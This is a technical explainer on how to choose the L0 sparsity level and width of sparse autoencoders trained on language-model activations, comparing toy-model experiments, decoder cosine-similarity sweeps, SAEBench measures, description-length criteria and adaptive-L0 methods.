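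When a controller tunes the sparsity penalty, a temporary drop below the true L0 is therefore more serious than a temporary rise above it. The experiment used only BatchTopK and one synthetic dataset, so it doesn't show how long or deep a drop must be to cause lasting harm in a JumpReLU or L1 SAE.

### Why narrower SAEs have a lower best L0

An SAE with fewer latents than the data has features does best when it represents only the most frequent features, so its best L0 should be below the true L0 of the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature model at L0s from 1 to 20. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are active at once, compared with 11 of all 50. The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, while those with an L0 well above or below that mixed features much more.

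The full model's true L0 of 11 would therefore have been too high for the narrow SAE, allowing about 3.4 more active latents per input than the represented features need. The best L0 also grows more slowly than the width, because each added latent represents a rarer feature. Doubling the width from 25 to 50 raises the best L0 by less than half.

Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own. This is feature hedging caused by the SAE's width, and no choice of L0 removes it entirely. In the two-feature experiments of Chanin and colleagues, adding a second latent did remove it. The SAE then learned both features perfectly, whether they were correlated or anti-correlated, even with a weak L1 penalty.

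They also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both the enlarged SAE and the original for the same number of extra tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent's direction. They measured how far the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

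One added latent fired on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link to stylesheets. Across widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest had some. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a small width did. These results don't show how much L0 affects mixing in general, because the measure detects only features that gain a latent when the SAE grows. It can miss mixing between features that both had latents from the start.

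Hedging is a particular problem for Matryoshka SAEs because their smallest nested dictionaries are in effect very narrow SAEs. The nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. When a parent feature has child features, hedging adds some of the children's directions to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues used this opposition to offset the two effects by changing how much the smaller dictionaries count in the loss. In a model with one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the effects nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

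Width and L0 therefore have to be chosen together. A wider SAE reduces hedging but needs a higher L0 to represent the extra features. At the old L0, its latents would still mix features, now because L0 is too low. In the toy model, the right L0 for each width is the sum of the known firing rates, but for a language model the trainer has to estimate it from the SAEs themselves.

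## Choosing a target L0 for a language model

Nobody can count the features active in a language model, so a trainer has to judge an L0 by the SAEs it produces. Reconstruction is a poor guide because it improves as L0 rises and favours latents that mix features when L0 is held low. The trainer can instead check the decoder for signs of mixed features, test the latents on labelled tasks, or measure how compactly the SAE describes the activations. These methods can give quite different L0s.

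### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

Here $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $n$ is the number of latents. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

To see why mixing raises this average, suppose that all features are perpendicular and that each latent contains its own feature $f_i$ plus some of a shared feature $g$:

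$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

The cosine similarity of two such latents is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. It is zero if the latents match their features, and 0.09 if both contain a component of 0.3. The absolute value stops positive and negative components from cancelling in the average. An L0 that is too high can also raise $c_{\text{dec}}$. For example, the tilted latents in the previous section, $f_1 - 0.2 f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.2 f_1$, have a cosine similarity of −0.38.

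On the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the curves for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were broadly the same. The minimum stayed at roughly the same L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap by packing them into 40 dimensions. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum was at about 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most frequent features. Someone training an SAE can therefore use $c_{\text{dec}}$ without knowing how many features the SAE has left out.

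In a language model, the baseline for $c_{\text{dec}}$ is above zero. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent also had a component of 0.2 along the same feature, the average would rise to about 0.040. If only a tenth of the latents had it, 1% of the pairs would be affected, and the average would rise by about 0.0002. So $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly detects frequent features that are mixed into a large share of the latents, and it hardly changes when mixing is confined to small groups of related latents.

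A low value also doesn't prove that the latents mean anything, because an SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions, like the one Korznikov and colleagues trained, would score about 0.017. The measure is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0.

### Sweeps on two language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0s, on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with three random seeds per L0. Their second test was sparse probing, which selects a few latents that best separate examples with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from examples without it, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. Their benchmark has more than 100 sparse probing tasks.

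On Llama, the curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 looked much like the one from the toy model, with a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, just above the steep part, and probing performance also peaked there.

They also trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this time on a billion tokens. The minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250–300 for JumpReLU. They conclude that the correct L0 for this layer is around 200–250.

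The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, because the elbow of $c_{\text{dec}}$ is preferred to the minimum partly because it coincides with the peak in probing. An elbow has no exact definition, and on layer 5 of Gemma the minimum would have given a different target L0.

Probing scores could also rise with L0 for a reason unrelated to mixing, since an SAE with more active latents preserves more of the information in an activation. That wouldn't explain why the scores fall again above an L0 of 200, which fits better with the latents getting worse. The peak is fairly shallow, though, with layer 12 F1 scores roughly between 0.78 and 0.84 when using 16 latents per task.

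Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these limits. They consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, than for finding the exact optimum. Where labelled tasks exist, they recommend using them alongside $c_{\text{dec}}$. The measure should be most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, which may have no probing benchmark.

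### One L0 for latents with different thresholds

A single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Suppose one latent's value is above 2 when its feature is present and below 1 otherwise, and a second latent's value is above 8 when its feature is present and below 5 otherwise. With a shared threshold of 4, the first latent misses its feature when its value is between 2 and 4, and the second fires falsely when its value is between 4 and 5. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first latent's misses but cause more false activations in the second. Separate thresholds of 1.5 and 6 would avoid both kinds of error.

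Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this in their BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12. They projected activations onto the decoder directions and plotted how often each value occurred. A latent that contains parts of many features should have sizeable positive and negative projections on unrelated inputs, which widens the peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a separate hump appeared at projections above 10.

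They suspect that some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had become mixtures. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the plot pools all the latents, and a group that responds strongly to a large share of inputs might produce a similar hump without any mixing.

The comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, is stronger evidence. At high L0, their $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less than it did in the BatchTopK SAEs, and they did much better at probing. Their thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 increased, as one would expect if each threshold were settling near the best value for its latent.

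Encoder biases in BatchTopK SAEs can partly act as separate thresholds for each latent. Lowering a latent's bias by 1 changes when it fires in the same way as raising its threshold by 1, but it also lowers the latent's value by 1 whenever it fires. This may be why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that encoder biases varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs.

If the result holds generally, setting L0 too high is a smaller mistake with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK. However, JumpReLU was slightly worse at high L0 on SynthSAEBench.

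### L0 in released SAEs

Most public SAEs have an L0 far below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs that appear both in the SAELens library and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall et al. offer SAEs with target L0s of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. They generally recommend the middle range but say the best choice may depend on the use. He et al. chose somewhat higher targets, 80 and 160, for their SAEs on Qwen3.

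The middle L0 range of Gemma Scope 2, 30–60, is between a seventh and a third of the L0 at which probing peaked on Gemma 2 2B. Width makes the gap harder to explain, because McDougall and colleagues recommend SAEs with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents, and a wider SAE should need a higher L0. But Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, so their sweeps cannot show that 30–60 is wrong for those models.

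One reason to prefer a low L0 is that it leaves people fewer latents to interpret. To see what an SAE finds in one token, someone has to look up 40 latents at an L0 of 40 and 200 at an L0 of 200. The difference grows in circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect those in the next. For a 20-token prompt and a 30-layer model with one SAE per layer, there are 24,000 active latents at an L0 of 40 and 120,000 at an L0 of 200. Between two adjacent layers, a single token has 1,600 possible links at an L0 of 40 and 40,000 at an L0 of 200.

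A low L0 avoids these problems only by making each latent account for more of the activation. If the latents are mixtures of features, the shorter list of active latents is easier to read but describes the model less accurately. A reader can also shorten the list from an SAE with a high L0 by looking only at the strongest latents, though this works less well for circuits, where many weak latents could have a large combined effect.

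Whether accuracy in this sense matters depends on what the SAE is for. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* agreed that trainers should look for a correct L0, but only insofar as they want to recover the true features. Someone using an SAE to find spurious correlations in a dataset, for example, could choose the L0 at which it finds the most.

### Which measures favour low or high L0

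Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with L0s from 20 to 1,000 in SAEBench, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their measures disagree about the best L0:

| Measure | What earns a good score | L0 it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a latent and predict when it fires | Low |
| Sparse probing | A few latents are enough to detect a concept | Moderate |
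| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | Moderate |
| Feature absorption | A latent for a general concept still fires on specific cases | High |
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the reconstructions | High |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact, such as a city's country, but not its language | Above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing the latents for one class affects only that class | Above 400 |

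The preference for L0s above 400 surprised Karvonen and colleagues, since most researchers use SAEs with L0s between 20 and 200. They suggest a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which fits the toy-model results on mixing.

Absorption falls steeply as L0 rises, even within the usual range. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of 0.317 at a target L0 of 20, 0.267 at 40 and 0.116 at 80. Explained variance rose only from 0.831 to 0.882, so someone who looked only at reconstruction could easily underestimate how much the latents had changed.

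Only automated interpretability clearly favours a low L0, but its score depends on how well a language model predicts when a latent fires, so it tests the encoder and can miss problems in the decoder. For example, a latent could fire only on text about dogs and be described that way, while its decoder direction also contains parts of "cat" and "pet food". The description would be right about when the latent fires but wrong about what it adds to the reconstruction, or what steering with it would do.

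The measures that favour a moderate or high L0 have problems too. Chanin's test with an ideal SAE on synthetic data showed that spurious correlation removal can rank correct latents below worse ones. Loss recovered rises with any improvement in reconstruction that helps the model, whatever the latents represent. He and colleagues saw the same pattern on Qwen3-1.7B, where raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal.

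Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a reasonable compromise. This range reflects their judgement about how to balance the measures, which they warn against combining into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. It overlaps with the upper two ranges of Gemma Scope 2 but is below the 200 suggested by the probing sweeps. The two sets of probing results don't necessarily conflict, because SAEBench focuses on classifiers that use a single latent, while the other study's layer 12 classifiers use 16.

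### Searching for L0 during training

A sweep requires training a separate SAE for each L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ within one run. Their SynthSAEBench controller is given a target, so a single measurement is enough to determine whether L0 is too high or too low. The search for the minimum has no target, and one value of $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower L0, so the search has to change L0 and measure how $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds.

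The search changes L0 by a small amount $\delta$, trains for 100 steps and measures $c_{\text{dec}}$ again, averaged over the last 10 steps to reduce noise. The estimated slope is

$$g = \frac{c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}} - c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{old}}}{\delta}$$

If L0 goes from 300 to 298 and $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls from 0.0210 to 0.0208, the slope is $-0.0002/{-2} = 0.0001$. A positive slope means L0 should go down further. The search passes the slope to Adam, which computes the next L0.

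On the flat part of the curve the slope is mostly noise, and L0 could stay there indefinitely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add 10% of the slope's size to each estimate, so that L0 drifts downwards. For example, if noise gives alternating slopes of 0.0001 and −0.0001, the biased slopes are 0.00011 and −0.00009, which lower L0 on average. Adam scales its steps to the typical size of recent slopes, so L0 would drift at about a tenth of its full speed. Where the curve is steep, the bias is too small to reverse the direction in which L0 moves.

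The formula in the paper subtracts the 10% instead of adding it. An optimiser that minimises $c_{\text{dec}}$ would then push L0 up, contrary to the stated aim. Anyone who implements the method should check the sign.

The search worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The starting L0, the size of the bias, Adam's learning rate and the limits on $\delta$ all strongly affected how fast L0 moved. The shallow slope near the correct L0 also makes it easy to overshoot into the range that does lasting damage to latents.

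Another difficulty may be that $c_{\text{dec}}$ also changes because the SAE is learning. Suppose it falls by 0.0001 between measurements regardless of L0. If L0 has just gone down by 1, the estimated slope is 0.0001 and the search lowers L0 again, while if L0 has just gone up by 1, the slope is −0.0001 and the search raises it again. L0 would keep moving in whichever direction it started.

With BatchTopK, the search can set L0 directly. With an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, a controller would have to adjust the sparsity penalty until the SAE reached each new L0. The SynthSAEBench controller needs thousands of steps to make a large change in the coefficient, so measuring every 100 steps would not leave nearly enough time to reach the new L0.

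### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, so with enough data its cost is negligible next to that of the encoded activations. For each active latent, the sender has to say which latent it is and what value it has. With $n$ latents and $B$ bits per value, an activation takes at most about

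$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, this is $65 \times 21.6 \approx 1{,}405$ bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376.

At a fixed L0, the description length depends on the number of latents only through its logarithm. With 32,768 latents and 7 bits per value, each active latent takes 22 bits to describe, and doubling the width raises this to 23. The wider SAE therefore gives a shorter description if it reaches the same error with an L0 at least 4.4% lower.

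At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, only one of which is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but their formula adds 7 bits for the value to 1,999 bits for identifying the latent, which makes 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead. The ordinary SAE still has the shorter description, but by much less. It also has the advantage of being allowed some error, since it explains 93% of the variance while the alternatives are exact.

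A sparse autoencoder can lower L0 by adding latents for combinations of features, and description length can penalise this. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. Two latents give an L0 of 0.2. Adding a third for red triangles, and keeping the other two off when it fires, lowers L0 to 0.19. But if an ideal code records separately whether each latent is on, the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If red triangles made up 8% of inputs instead of 1%, the third latent would shorten the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits.

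To choose an SAE this way, a trainer sets a maximum error, trains SAEs with different widths and L0s that meet it, and picks the one with the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits, while narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which many digits share.

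The comparison needs equal error. Otherwise the best L0 would be zero, because at a fixed width and precision the formula always gives fewer bits for a lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this requirement makes the method unusable for choosing L0 at a given width, since SAEs of the same width with different L0s will rarely have the same error. Whoever trains the SAE then has to choose an error instead of an L0, and it is no clearer what that error should be.

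Minimising description length can also favour an SAE whose latents mix features. On the fifty-feature toy model, such an SAE had a lower error at an L0 of 5 than the correct dictionary. If the error limit were set at that lower error, the correct dictionary would need more active latents and more bits to meet it, so the trainer would choose the SAE with mixed latents. A much stricter limit would favour the correct dictionary, but setting it requires knowing how much of a real activation an ideal SAE could explain.

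More recent work uses description length to compare architectures, a purpose that suits it better. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones that activate latents in small groups, on the vision model DINOv3. At the same error, the grouped SAEs needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and groups of two to four gave the shortest descriptions. These results don't establish which L0 to choose.

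### Training at several L0s, or a different one for each input

A trainer who can't identify the right L0 might train at two at once, with the weighted loss from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{k_1} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{k_2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{k}$ is the reconstruction error with an L0 of $k$ and β is a weight. On the toy model with a true L0 of about 5, the two L0s were 4 and 8. The weight that left some mixing was β = 1, and the one that recovered every feature was β = 20, so the high L0 had to count for far more than the low one. The post has no results on a language model.

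*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses a similar loss, the plain average of the reconstruction errors at a series of L0s. The goal is an SAE that people can use at whichever L0 suits them, so that someone could read 20 latents per token and switch to 200 for a more accurate reconstruction. The toy result gives some reason for caution, because if several L0s in the series are below the true one, the error term for each rewards mixing, and a plain average doesn't reduce the weight of those terms.

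Other methods let L0 vary between inputs. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from a model's activations. The predicted rating sets how many latents a TopK SAE may use, between a minimum and a maximum. They say this avoids training a separate SAE for each sparsity level. But the trainer still has to choose the minimum and maximum. A text halfway up the scale gets the number halfway between them, so doubling both would double the L0. It is also unclear whether texts that seem complex to a reader activate more features at each token.

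Stępień and colleagues train a small network to predict the number of latents for each input, using the reconstruction error instead of ratings. Minimizing this error alone would lead the network to predict as many latents as possible, so the loss includes a penalty when the average rises above a target. On Gemma 2 2B, targets of 20, 40 and 80 gave L0s of 18.0, 36.7 and 74.4. Absorption was somewhat lower than with BatchTopK at the same targets, but explained variance was about one percentage point lower and training took about 6 hours instead of 2.5. The method distributes a given L0 between inputs, but the trainer still has to choose the average. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) also leaves this choice to the trainer. It adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs for vision models but keeps a chosen number of latents per input.

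Approximate Feature Activation SAEs come closer to setting L0 automatically. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the method assumes that features are as close to perpendicular as possible, and keeps adding latents until the combined length of the active ones is close to that of the input. The loss has an extra setting that may affect L0, and in practice L0 seems to be much higher than most people consider usable. This could mean that the usual L0s are too low, or that the assumption is wrong. If features that occur together tend to point in similar directions, their sum is longer than if they were perpendicular, and the method would keep adding latents after finding all the real features.
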